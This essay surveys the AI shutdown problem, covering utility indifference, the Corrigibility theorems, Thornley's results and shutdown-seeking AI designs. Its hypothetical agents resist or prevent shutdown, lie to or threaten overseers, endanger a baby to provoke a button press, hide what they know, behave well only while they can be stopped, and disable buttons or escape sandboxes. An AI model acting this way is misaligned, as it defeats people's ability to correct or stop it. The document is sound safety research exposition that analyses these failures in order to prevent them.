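# Why a robot might press its own stop button: equal rewards, utility indifference and shutdown-seeking AI

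## Why would a robot press its own stop button?

The shutdown problem, or stop button problem, is how to design an artificial agent that stops when people press its stop button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise does its job well. "Stop button" covers any means by which people can switch the agent off, such as a knob on its chest or a command at a terminal. Kettles and chess programs don't pose this problem because they can't take their own switches into account. The problem arises when an agent reasons about the world in general, including its button, and chooses actions by how well they serve a goal.

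If designers reward a robot as much for being off as for finishing its task, it may switch itself off at once or try to get people to do it. This failure is less obvious than the one most writing on the subject covers, in which agents resist shutdown. The standard formal treatment is *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. A popular version from 2017 uses the example of a robot, a baby and a cup of tea.

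### The tea robot

On 3 March 2017, the YouTube channel Computerphile published *AI "stop button" problem*, a video with Rob Miles, a science communicator who specialises in AI safety (Miles, 2017). Miles imagines a generally intelligent robot whose owner tells it to make tea. A baby is in the way, but nobody has told the robot that babies matter, so it heads straight for the kettle, and the owner reaches for the stop button.

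The robot's next action depends on its utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. In a later podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), Miles retold the story with a vase in place of the baby and gave about the simplest possible utility function, which assigns 1 to any world with a cup of tea on the desk and 0 to every other world. Since no plan is sure to work, the robot chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Miles said in the interview that nothing real behaves quite like this. A good deal of thinking about AI still rests on this idealisation.

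Writing the baby into the utility function isn't enough, because the designer would also have to write in the vase, the cat, and so on without end. Miles said in the interview that a system which protects the twenty things its owner cares about most will still sacrifice the twenty-first if that helps with the goal. The button is there for the mistakes that nobody foresaw, but it is hard to decide what score the robot should get when the button is pressed.

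Suppose the robot gets no reward when its button is pressed. It can't make tea once it is off, so it fights off its owner to stop them pressing the button, and it runs over the baby too. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a formal study of a robot that can disable its own off switch, makes the point that even a robot with no preference between life and death must avoid death if death would keep it from its goal. An undated explainer with the same title as the video, *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, compares this to a parent who sets no value on their own life but would still fight off a killer, because a dead parent cannot protect a child. The owner would like the robot to be corrigible, meaning that it tolerates or helps people's attempts to correct it or switch it off, but a utility function that is only about tea gives it no reason to be.

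The natural fix is to give the robot the same reward whether it makes the tea or its stop button is pressed. But pressing the button is easier. To make tea, the robot has to walk to the kitchen, boil a kettle and carry back a full cup, while the button is within reach. So it presses the button straight away and turns itself off.

A large reward for shutdown also doesn't distinguish between situations where the robot should shut down and those where it shouldn't. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises this problem for robots that learn their goals from people, a kind of design that Miles later discussed in Computerphile's *Stop Button Solution?* (2017). The reward applies whether the robot has the right reward function or a faulty one. A tea robot has the same reason to press its button when its path to the kitchen is clear as when it is about to crush a baby.

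Miles next moves the button to a place that only the owner can reach. The scores have not changed, so the robot still does best when the button is pressed, but now it must get the owner to press it. It can lie, make threats, or head for the baby on purpose, because that makes people rush to press the button. The motive may also appear halfway through a job. In a comment on *Stop button*, an online post that proposes its own design, a reader imagines an agent that works happily until it lowers its estimate of how much reward the work will bring. Shutdown then becomes attractive, and the agent considers frightening people into switching it off.

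If the reward for the button is slightly lower than the reward for tea, the first problem returns. A press would reduce the robot's reward, so the robot has a reason to prevent one. It may not resist openly. In the interview, Miles described a robot that behaves well while its owner can switch it off, then pursues its goal in its own way once the owner no longer can.

Another option is to fit the button without telling the robot. Miles gives two reasons why this fails. A general intelligence learns about people, so it would guess that the builders of a powerful machine had fitted it with a switch. Once the robot suspects this, it also has a reason to hide its suspicion, so its owner can't infer much from seeing no sign that it knows. Secrecy does work for narrow systems, in a sense. In Clearer Thinking's interview, Miles gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that considers only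 the board. Pulling its plug is not a Go move, so AlphaGo cannot plan against it. A general agent can plan for somebody walking towards the plug as it can for any other event.

### The same argument in numbers

The following figures are an illustration and do not come from the video. Let tea score 100 and no tea score 0. The robot expects to succeed with probability 0.95, and the effort costs it 5 on the same scale. Trying to make tea is then worth

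$$0.95 \times 100 - 5 = 90.$$

If being switched off also scores 100, and pressing the button loses no points, the robot presses it because it would score only 90 otherwise. If it can't reach the button, it would sacrifice up to 10 points to get somebody else to press it.

If shutdown scores 80, the robot no longer presses the button, because it can score 90 by not pressing. But if its owner is certain to press the button before the robot starts, the robot would lose 10 points, so it would accept up to 10 points' worth of extra effort to prevent that. If the chance of a press is one half, the limit is 5 points. If shutdown scores zero, as it did at Miles's starting point, avoiding a certain press is worth 90 points.

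The robot scores 100 if the tea reaches the desk and 100 if it is switched off. But it has to choose between actions rather than outcomes, and making tea takes effort and can fail. Trying to make the tea is therefore worth 90, while pressing the stop button is worth 100.

After Boing Boing (2017) linked to the video, an anonymous poster in the site's forum thread, *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, complained that Miles had slipped in an extra preference by making the robot like whatever is quick and easy. The example above does include an extra term for effort, but the argument holds without it. If effort is zero, trying for tea is worth 95, which is still less than the 100 for pressing the button. The two are equal only if getting tea takes no effort and is certain to succeed.

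The same poster proposed making the tea worthless as soon as the robot recognises an attempt to press the button. That mostly moves the conflict to an earlier moment. If shutdown is worth 80, the reward available to the robot drops from 90 to 80 when its owner starts to reach for the button. The robot therefore has an incentive, worth up to 10 units, to make sure that the owner never starts to reach or that the robot itself never notices.

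Is a button worth slightly less than the attempt always resisted, then? Not quite, and the numbers show what it depends on. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, another online post, lists three things such an agent can do: press its own button, break the button and then do the job, or just do the job. Write $s$ for the score of shutdown, $p$ for the probability that a person presses before the robot starts, and $c$ for what it costs the robot to break the button. In the tea example the three options are worth

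$$s, \qquad 90 - c, \qquad (1-p)\times 90 + p \times s.$$

People want the robot to choose the third option. For that option to be at least as good for the robot as the others, $s$ must be no higher than 90, and $c$ must be at least $p \times (90 - s)$. If $s$ is 88 and the press is certain, resisting gains the robot only 2 before subtracting $c$, so the robot would allow the press if $c$ were more than 2. In this toy case, values of $s$ just under 90 are therefore workable.

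This is unreliable. $c$ is the least utility the robot can lose by resisting, and a clever robot will find ways to resist that lose it very little. Lying may lose it almost nothing, and hurting the baby loses it nothing because the baby isn't in the utility function. The value of trying also doesn't stay at 90. Suppose shutdown is scored at 88. If somebody has already filled the kettle and the effort falls to 2, trying is worth 93, and the robot will give up as much as 5 to avoid a certain press. If the milk has run out and the chance of success falls to one half, trying is worth 45, and the robot switches itself off. The designers would have to know the robot's own estimate of its prospects each time and set the shutdown score to match.

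Another approach is to leave the scores alone and make the button physically harder to press or disable. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) examines agents that can press or disable their own buttons, and suggests building the agent and button so that either action would take substantial physical resources. In the example, a robot that scores 100 for shutdown stops pressing once a press takes more than 10 points off its score. This seems to work decently against what the robot can do with its own hands, but much less well against what it can do by talking to its owner. The paper also judges that, for most agents, an attack that makes the agent silently disable its button is more dangerous than one that makes it press the button. That seems right for the tea robot too, because an owner notices at once when the robot has turned itself off, but may not notice a disabled button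 until they need it.

### The broom and the cauldron

The argument predates the video. On 5 May 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of advanced AI, gave a talk at Stanford University that included a "suspend button". In his notes to the talk, *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), Yudkowsky identifies this as the shutdown problem from *Corrigibility*.

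The example comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In MIRI's abridged transcript *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky gives the broom a utility function of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Even with this modest-looking goal, the broom keeps pouring, because it can always make a full cauldron slightly more probable, and a 99.99 per cent chance is better than a 99.9 per cent chance. When Mickey tries to stop it, he finds that it has made more brooms. It made them because they raise the odds of a full cauldron, and Yudkowsky stresses that it has no urge to survive or reproduce.

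Yudkowsky then adds the button and makes the utility function depend on it:

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full and the button is off} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty and the button is off} \\ 1 & \text{if the broom is suspended and the button is on} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In Yudkowsky's 2016 talk, a broom scores 1 for filling a cauldron and 1 for being suspended, so its rewards are equal, like the tea robot's. Suspending itself is very easy, whereas the cauldron may leak or tip over, so the broom probably expects more utility with the button on. This difference comes only from uncertainty, since the utility function doesn't penalize effort. Yudkowsky says the broom will then "troll you into pressing the button, or just press the button itself". The talk described both behaviours ten months before the video.

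Yudkowsky also allowed for the reverse. If suspension looked risky to the broom, it would try to keep people away from the button. Equal scores therefore do not guarantee that an agent presses. They make it favour whichever outcome it can get more surely or more cheaply, and for a tea robot with a button in reach there is not much doubt which that is. (The slide shown at Stanford, in Yudkowsky's *AI Alignment* (2016), has the inequality backwards, giving the higher expected utility to the case where the button is off, while the line below it says that the robot tries to make you press. An adapted set of slides, Soares's *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, has the sign the right way round.)

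Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used the broom example in a talk at Google published on 18 April 2017, about six weeks after the video. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) says that Yudkowsky's talk inspired his own. Miles's sources are harder to trace. According to the notes to his 2021 interview, he has helped MIRI explain its research to the public, but that does not show where the tea robot came from.

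Soares also argues that the broom will try to get the button pressed or keep it unpressed, depending on which job looks easier. He adds that "suspended" has to be defined before scores can be considered, and that this is difficult. A broom could technically meet the definition while a second broom, which it had built earlier, went on filling the cauldron. The first broom would then meet its goal whether or not anyone had pressed the button.

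Both speakers then moved on from equal scores to equal expected utilities. In the tea example, this means scoring shutdown at 90 instead of 100, and changing the figure whenever the robot's prospects change. This is utility indifference, the proposal that *Corrigibility* examines with theorems. Soares set three requirements for any method of combining the two goals: an operator must be able to switch between them, the system must have no incentive to control which one is active, and it must have an incentive to prevent its ordinary work from accidentally damaging the switch. He said in 2017 that nobody at MIRI had found a way to meet all three at once.

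## Can the value of being switched off be balanced exactly?

The tea robot expects 90 points from trying to make tea, so a shutdown score of 90 should give it no reason to press its stop button or to keep people from pressing it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses a small formal model to test whether designers can achieve and maintain that balance.

### The model and its five conditions

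The model has three steps. The agent takes an action, $a_1$. People then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a second action, $a_2$, which may or may not be a shutdown. Any manipulation happens in the first step, because $a_1$ can change the probability of a press. For example, the agent might lie to its programmers or build a second machine that has no button.

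The programmers start with two utility functions. Normal utility, $U_N$, is a first attempt at describing what they want, and they don't trust it. Shutdown utility, $U_S$, favours shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function, $U$, that meets five conditions:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down once somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
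3. It gives the agent no incentive to press its own button or to cause a press in any other way.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, the agent maximises normal utility.

The tea robot broke the third condition when it switched itself off. This condition matters, even though a robot that is off can't hurt anyone, because the robot may not be able to reach the button. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent with a strong incentive to be shut down, but no access to the button, might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it. Miles's robot does this when it heads for the baby.

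### Too low, too high, and 90

The simplest combination uses normal utility if nobody presses and gives a fixed score, $c$, for shutting down after a press. Write $v_N(a_1)$ for the normal utility that the agent expects from $a_1$ if nobody presses, and $p(a_1)$ for the probability of a press. Then

$$E[U; a_1] = (1 - p(a_1)) \times v_N(a_1) + p(a_1) \times c.$$

Theorem 1 covers an action that costs the agent some normal utility but makes a press less likely. If $c$ is low enough, the agent takes it. Theorem 2 covers an action that costs some normal utility but makes a press more likely, and the agent takes that one if $c$ is high enough. Let $v$ be the value of the agent's default action if nobody presses, $q$ the probability that nobody does, $\chi$ the cost of manipulating, and $\delta$ the amount by which manipulating shifts the probability. The agent pays to prevent a press if

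$$c < v - \chi - \frac{q\chi}{\delta}$$

and pays to cause one if

$$c > v - \chi + \frac{q\chi}{\delta}.$$

Suppose a tea robot with $v = 90$ thinks the probability of a press is 0.5, and that lying takes 2 points off $v$ and can raise or lower that probability by 0.4. (These figures are only illustrative.) The robot lies to keep its owner away from the button if shutdown scores less than 85.5, and to bring its owner to the button if shutdown scores more than 90.5. In between, it leaves the button alone. If lying takes off only 0.2 points, that range shrinks to between 89.55 and 90.05. So the shutdown score has to be almost exactly right for an agent that loses little by manipulating people. Soares and colleagues suggest setting it to the most normal utility that the agent can get without a press, which for the tea robot is 90.

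But a score of 90 is right only at the start, because the robot's prospects change, which is also why 88 was unreliable. Once the water has boiled and finishing is worth 98, the robot would give up to 8 points to avoid a press that was otherwise certain. If the kettle breaks and finishing is worth only 40, the robot presses the button.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explainer, uses a casino game to show that new information alone can upset the balance. A blue box holds \$100 if a covered coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails. A red box always holds \$50. The player gets the blue box unless somebody presses a button, which switches the prize to the red box. The player has no reason to touch the button while the coin is covered. Once it is uncovered, a player who sees tails will press the button, and one who sees heads will keep everybody away from it.

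### Armstrong's correction term

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later a co-author of *Corrigibility*, had already proposed a score that changes with the agent's prospects. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose goals nobody fully understands and a guard with a finger on a detonator. If the AI planned to turn against people, it would normally deal with the guard first. Armstrong proposed adjusting its utility function so that it values being blown up exactly as much as carrying on. Dealing with the guard would then only complicate the plan, so the AI would probably not bother, and the guard could still stop it. The adjustment works with whatever utilities the AI already has, so nobody has to understand them. The online reference work Arbital, in its own entry titled *Utility indifference*, calls this the first proposal for solving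 the shutdown problem.

The version in *Corrigibility* adds a correction term, $f(a_1)$, to the shutdown utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

The added part gives the agent the value it would have expected without a press, so it loses nothing by being stopped. The subtracted part removes the value it expects to get from shutting down, so it gains nothing either. The agent recalculates $f$ for each action it considers. In effect, shutdown is worth 98 to the tea robot once the water has boiled and 40 if the kettle breaks.

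Theorem 4 follows in two lines. After a press, the agent expects

$$E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1] + f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1],$$

because the two shutdown terms cancel. That is also what it expects without a press. Both cases are worth the same, so their probabilities no longer matter:

$$E[U; a_1] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1].$$

The agent therefore chooses its first action as a maximiser of normal utility would if it were sure that nobody would press the button. It still shuts down after a press, because $f$ is by then a constant and the choice of $a_2$ depends only on $U_S$, which favours shutting down.

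This correction removes the robot's motive for heading for the baby in Miles's case. Suppose the robot can't reach the button and its owner won't press it unprovoked. If the robot heads for the baby, the owner presses the button with probability 0.99; otherwise, the robot is left with prospects worth 85. When shutdown scored 100, this detour was worth 99.85 and simply making the tea was worth 90. With the correction, the detour is worth 85, so the robot makes the tea.

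The formula doesn't work, though, if the robot presses the button itself and the press is certain to work. "No press" then has probability zero, so there is nothing to average over and $f(a_1)$ has no value. Armstrong saw in 2010 that the calculation could end in zero divided by zero, and recommended tying the correction to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability doesn't change whatever the AI learns. Carey and Everitt (2023) assume in their result on indifference in *Human Control* that every instruction keeps a positive probability whatever the agent does. Designers could arrange this by making the button fail once in a million presses. Pressing would then be worth what the robot could still earn after a failed press, which is a little under 90 if pressing wastes any effort.

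### Managing the news

The agent described by Theorem 4 acts as if nobody will press the button, although it knows that somebody may. Soares and colleagues show with a coin how this goes wrong. Normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If it watches, the absence of a press tells it nothing about the coin. If it builds the arm, nobody presses only when the coin has landed heads. So

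$$E[U; \text{watch}] = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5,$$

$$E[U; \text{arm}] = 1 \times 10 + 0 \times 0 = 10.$$

The agent builds the arm, which switches it off half the time, whenever the coin lands tails. Heads is no more likely than it was, but the agent's calculation now leaves out tails because it leaves out the case where the agent is switched off. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in criticising evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what it would be evidence for, even if the action doesn't bring it about.

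The tea robot has the same incentive. Its 90 points allow for a 5 per cent chance of failure. If it had an arm that pressed the button whenever the tea was about to fail, every outcome without a press would be a success worth 95 points, so the robot would give up as many as 5 points to build the arm. The third condition fails again, though later in the job than it did with equal scores.

An agent that can't reach its button could commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press it then. Conversely, if people tend to shut the agent down when it gets news it regards as very good, it has a reason to change those people. I think the second case is more worrying, because normal utility may be wrong, and an agent that rates its results very highly may be the one that most needs stopping.

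*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a version that avoids the coin problem. The button's signal passes through a random process that almost always transmits it but very occasionally blocks it. The correction then compares a press that takes effect with a press whose signal is blocked. An online note, *indifference utility functions*, gives this comparison in full. In the coin example, both kinds of press happen only after tails, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

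The drawback is that the agent plans as if no press will ever take effect. Suppose the robot can make tea now for 90 points or wait an hour for fresh milk and make it for 95, and it knows that its owner will switch it off in half an hour. Armstrong proves that such an agent waits, so it is switched off before it makes any tea.

### Paying nothing to keep the button working

The correction also fails the fourth condition. In Theorem 6, the agent chooses between two first actions, one slightly better by normal utility and the other far better by shutdown utility. It always takes the one with more normal utility, however small that advantage and however bad the consequences for shutdown. This follows from Theorem 4, since shutdown utility doesn't appear in what the agent maximises. If an action ruins the agent's ability to shut down, $E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$ falls and $f(a_1)$ rises by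 the same amount, so their sum doesn't change.

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would take a little extra time, so the agent doesn't do it. Armstrong accepts that an indifferent AI may take the button apart if it needs the raw materials. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, point out that such an agent could also delete the correction term without gaining or losing expected reward. They suggest subtracting very slightly less than the full amount, which gives the agent a small incentive to keep the term.

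It isn't obvious how much normal utility an agent should give up to keep its button working. If it gives up any, it no longer acts exactly like a maximiser of normal utility before a press, so the fourth and fifth conditions conflict. An agent that must protect the button above all else may use enormous resources checking repeatedly that it can still shut down.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* adds a separate term that rewards the agent for keeping the equipment it would need for a minimally successful shutdown. In a toy simulation, an agent with this extra term accepted a loss to stop a process that threatened the equipment, while an agent with only the indifference correction did not.

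Carey and Everitt describe another repair, causal indifference, which they credit to Jessica Taylor. The agent maximises

$$E[U_N \mid \text{do(no press)}] + E[U_S \mid \text{do(press)}],$$

where "do" means that the agent imagines somebody setting the button by hand, whatever else is going on. Setting the button reveals nothing about the coin, so the arm gains the agent nothing. Shutdown utility now counts as well, so the agent has a reason to make the building machinery obey, and the formula has a value even for an action that makes a press certain. This looks like a real improvement on $f(a_1)$. But it gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed, and people who don't know what the agent is doing may not press when they should. Arbital also raises the suspicion that such an agent could misjudge the real world, because it ignores true correlations between the button and everything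 else.

### Thornley's theorems

The theorems in *Corrigibility* are about agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a similar result for a wider class. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice changes only the probability of a press. Thornley's First Theorem is that an agent which prefers what follows no press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent which prefers what follows a press will reliably try to cause one. It rests on six assumptions:

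- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts its own next choice and takes it into account now.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** shifting probability between prospects that the agent likes equally makes no difference to it.
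- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting that one.

An agent could escape by having no preference about whether the button is pressed. Thornley's Second Theorem shows that this is hard for a useful agent if its preferences are also complete, meaning that it can rank any two prospects or count them as equal. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs, so in at least 30 it has a reason to want the button pressed or not pressed.

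According to the Third Theorem, patient agents will also make sacrifices to get the outcome they prefer. In Thornley's example, an agent gives up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown and discover 101 at the next step.

Designers have to drop at least one assumption to get an agent that leaves the button alone. Thornley doubts that an agent without Backward Induction or Better Chances would be much use, and doesn't see how dropping Transitivity or the assumption about shifted lotteries would help. One of the four remaining candidates is Option Set Independence, which Armstrong's correction drops because it makes the value of shutdown depend on what else the agent could have done. Designers could also drop completeness, as Thornley's own proposal does, or make the agent impatient, though it would then be less useful.

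The remaining option is to train the agent to dislike tampering with its button. Thornley thinks this can be only part of a solution. An agent that has learned not to block the button may still build a decoy, and a dislike that was strong enough in training may be too weak to stop the agent when it finds an unusually good opportunity.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more hopeful about this assumption. A dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. If it cares about what people want, it won't be indifferent between obeying a request and dodging it, so the First Theorem no longer applies. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on could end badly. Thorstad grants that an AI may not always do what people want, but argues that ignoring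 an emphatic warning of catastrophe would be a much more extreme failure. This reply depends on the AI having learned to care about such requests, and the programmers in *Corrigibility* wanted a button because they couldn't be sure what their agent cared about.

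## Could a wish to be shut down make an AI safer?

The third condition in *Corrigibility* rules out agents that cause their own shutdown, as the tea robot does. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building such agents deliberately. Thorstad also thinks that an AI causing its own shutdown can be desirable. Goldstein and Robinson's AI has a single final goal, to be shut down, and does everything else as a means to it. Unlike Miles's robot, a shutdown-seeking robot gets no reward for making tea, so it makes tea only if doing so gets it switched off.

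### The button in the safe

Such a robot would be useless if it could reach its button. Goldstein and Robinson therefore add an "unfriendly environment" of barriers that keep the AI running until it has done useful work or gained a dangerous ability. Suppose the designers fear that their AI will learn to hack. They lock the stop button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack cryptographic codes, and they offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. The AI does the tasks unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and switches itself off instead of using the skill against people.

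The same method applies to other abilities. Designers worried about internet access can put the shutdown procedure on a website. Those worried about escape can lock a robot in one room and put the shutdown button in the next. Those worried about disobedience can order the AI not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal only by disobeying.

The tea robot shows what the barriers have to achieve. Suppose, again only for illustration, that being off scores 100 and everything else 0, with effort subtracted on the same scale. The owner switches the robot off when the tea arrives, so making tea is worth 90, as before. A robot that can't hack has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of opening the safe, so trying is worth 1 at most. Once it can hack, the safe is worth nearly 100 and it stops making tea. The design works in both cases. But heading for the baby makes the owner press the button with probability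 0.99, so that option is worth 99, and the designers have to get it below 90 as well.

### Three claimed benefits

The first benefit is that shutdown is easy to specify. Designers who want an AI to promote human flourishing must say what flourishing is, whereas they could define shutdown as the AI's use of computing power falling below a set level. They could try to train the AI to seek shutdown by putting a button in the training environment and giving a large reward for each press. The goal also stays the same whatever job the AI does. Goldstein and Robinson admit that training can still instil a goal the designers didn't intend. For example, an AI might learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down, and would then need somebody to keep switching it back on.

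The second benefit is avoiding what they call entrenchment, which means continuing to secure a goal after reaching it. Yudkowsky's broom does this when it keeps pouring water into a full cauldron. The problem arises for an agent that maximises expected utility, never completely rules out any possible event, and gets its utility from meeting or exceeding a target. An AI told to make at least a thousand paperclips might make a million, be 99.999 per cent sure it had succeeded, and still gain a little expected utility from checking again. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking. It also can't wrongly believe that it is off, because it would have to be running to believe anything.

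A shutdown-seeking AI could still entrench itself first. It might fear that a failed attempt at shutdown would be its last, and decide to disempower people before trying. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an attempt without an attack is more likely to succeed, because people would try to block an AI that was attacking them, and that people could also just let it shut down. This reply is decent for an AI that needs one successful press, but weaker for one that wants to stay off for good, since somebody might restart it and the surest way to prevent that is to leave nobody able to do so. An AI that wants only a temporary shutdown may also set up defences so that people can't disable it permanently while it is off.

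The third benefit is the tripwire, an arrangement that reveals or stops an AI once it gains a dangerous ability. A shutdown-seeking AI would trigger it by itself, so nobody would have to watch for the ability. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that such an AI would try harder than others to become dangerous, even though dangerous abilities could help it get shut down, because skills like hacking are useful for almost any goal. They also say the tripwire wouldn't catch an AI with some other goal that behaves well in tests until its makers release it, or one that starts out seeking shutdown but changes its goals.

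### When zero is the best score available

The idea has a precedent in the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents choose actions to collect numerical rewards. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, an idealised learning agent that no computer could run, and some related agents. These agents assign probabilities to what they will observe next, and the probabilities may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like a state that it can never leave and that always gives zero reward.

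The sign of the rewards therefore matters. Suppose one course of action gives a reward of 0.6 per step, another gives 0.3, and death gives 0. If we subtract 1 from each reward, the first two become −0.4 and −0.7, while death stays at 0. The first course is still better than the second, but death is now the best of the three instead of the worst. The relevant theorems apply to an agent that knows from the start how its environment works. If an action would bring certain, immediate death, this agent takes it when all rewards are negative, and avoids it when rewards are never negative and some alternative has a value above zero.

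AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it only ever observes steps that it survived. Its estimate of the chance of dying on its current course therefore shrinks towards zero, however dangerous that course is. It may still believe that some action it has never tried would kill it. A learner that seeks death has to find out what would kill it in some way other than by experience.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using negative rewards as a tripwire. The rewards would make an agent want to die, so it would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Nobody would have to specify the exact trigger. They added that such an agent is a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

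Working programs have shown a crude version of the effect by accident. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe it in agents that learn by imitating an expert. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a given step came from the expert and not from the learner. In an algorithm called AIRL, the learner's reward for the step is

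$$\log D - \log(1 - D).$$

Early in training, the learner imitates the expert poorly and the discriminator easily tells them apart, so the rewards tend to be negative. If $D$ is 0.1, for instance, the reward for a step is about −2.2. The algorithm implicitly assigns zero reward to everything after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners commonly end the episode early to avoid further penalties, instead of trying to imitate the expert. They address this by learning a reward for the end state too, instead of assuming it is zero.

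Positive rewards have the opposite effect. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot using an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for every step, which a formula turned into a constant positive reward. The robot had no expert to imitate but still reached about a third of the expert's score, because that task rewards it for keeping going. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, includes a pair of three-state tests to catch both biases. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one test and −1 in the other.

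The accident supports the claim that reward can train an agent to stop, although none of these learners had any concept of a stop button and ending an episode doesn't shut down the machine. It is much harder to know whether the same training would produce a general wish for shutdown that persists in situations unlike the agent's training.

### Conitzer's two sandboxes

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer works out the proposal in more detail. In his version, the AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is a useful task that it pursues if it can't shut down. The designers can thus use any other safety technique on the secondary goal and add the wish for shutdown as a failsafe.

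The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that limit what a program can reach. The designers make the inner one weak on purpose, so that any ability that would worry them should be enough to break out of it. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits just outside the inner sandbox. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. The AI communicates with people through a narrow channel, such as text messages.

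Each worrying ability needs its own route to shutdown. For web access, the designers could set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as it visits the site. For manipulation, Conitzer suggests opening the inner sandbox when the AI solves puzzles about what other people are thinking. The puzzles must be easier than manipulating the people at the other end of the channel, or the AI will manipulate those people first.

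Conitzer also gives an informal theorem, which describes an AI by a list of its levels of ability. Take any list that would make an AI dangerous. The theorem assumes that there is a lower list, with every ability weaker, for which four things hold:

1. An AI with the lower abilities, or anything above them, can break out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will at some point try out an AI between the lower list and the dangerous one, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
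3. That AI will break out and press the button immediately.
4. Developers will then stop creating stronger AI.

If all this is true of every dangerous list, nobody will build a dangerous AI, because an earlier, weaker one will have pressed its button and its developers will have stopped there.

Conitzer calls the assumptions strong but doesn't rank them. The first and fourth look hardest to meet. The first requires designers to foresee every dangerous ability and build an easier way to shut down for each, but the stop button was meant for mistakes that nobody foresaw. The fourth requires developers to give up a stronger product because a weaker one switched itself off.

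The second assumption fails if an AI's abilities jump, but developers can at least try to increase them in small steps. They can test the third assumption in the laboratory, though a successful test wouldn't prove it. An AI that has learned in training to complete every objective might delay its shutdown until it had done the secondary task as well as possible, perhaps changing a great deal in the world in the process.

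A more modest hope is that adding the wish never makes things worse. Conitzer notes that there is no general proof of even this, since an AI that escaped everybody's control might happen to turn out well. The wish can still help when the designers overlook one dangerous ability, because the AI may first gain another that they did anticipate, and that would trigger the wish.

### Harm as the quickest way out

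Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking because the AI would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson see this as a fault in the environment that designers can correct. Suppose an AI that should draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures so that people turn it off. They turn it off and adjust the next version so that misbehaving is less rewarding than drawing the animals. To defeat the proposal, a critic would have to show that no environment could make misbehaving less rewarding than the intended task. Goldstein and Robinson doubt this would be easy to show, but they leave open the possibility that it is true for superintelligent AI.

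One proposed adjustment is a "slow shutdown", in which people cut a misbehaving AI's computing power until it is barely running and can't manipulate anybody, rather than switching it off. For the tea robot, heading for the baby might then be worth much less than 90. But a patient robot that expects to be switched off eventually loses nothing by waiting, so this works only if the robot cares when it is switched off or its owner never switches it off completely.

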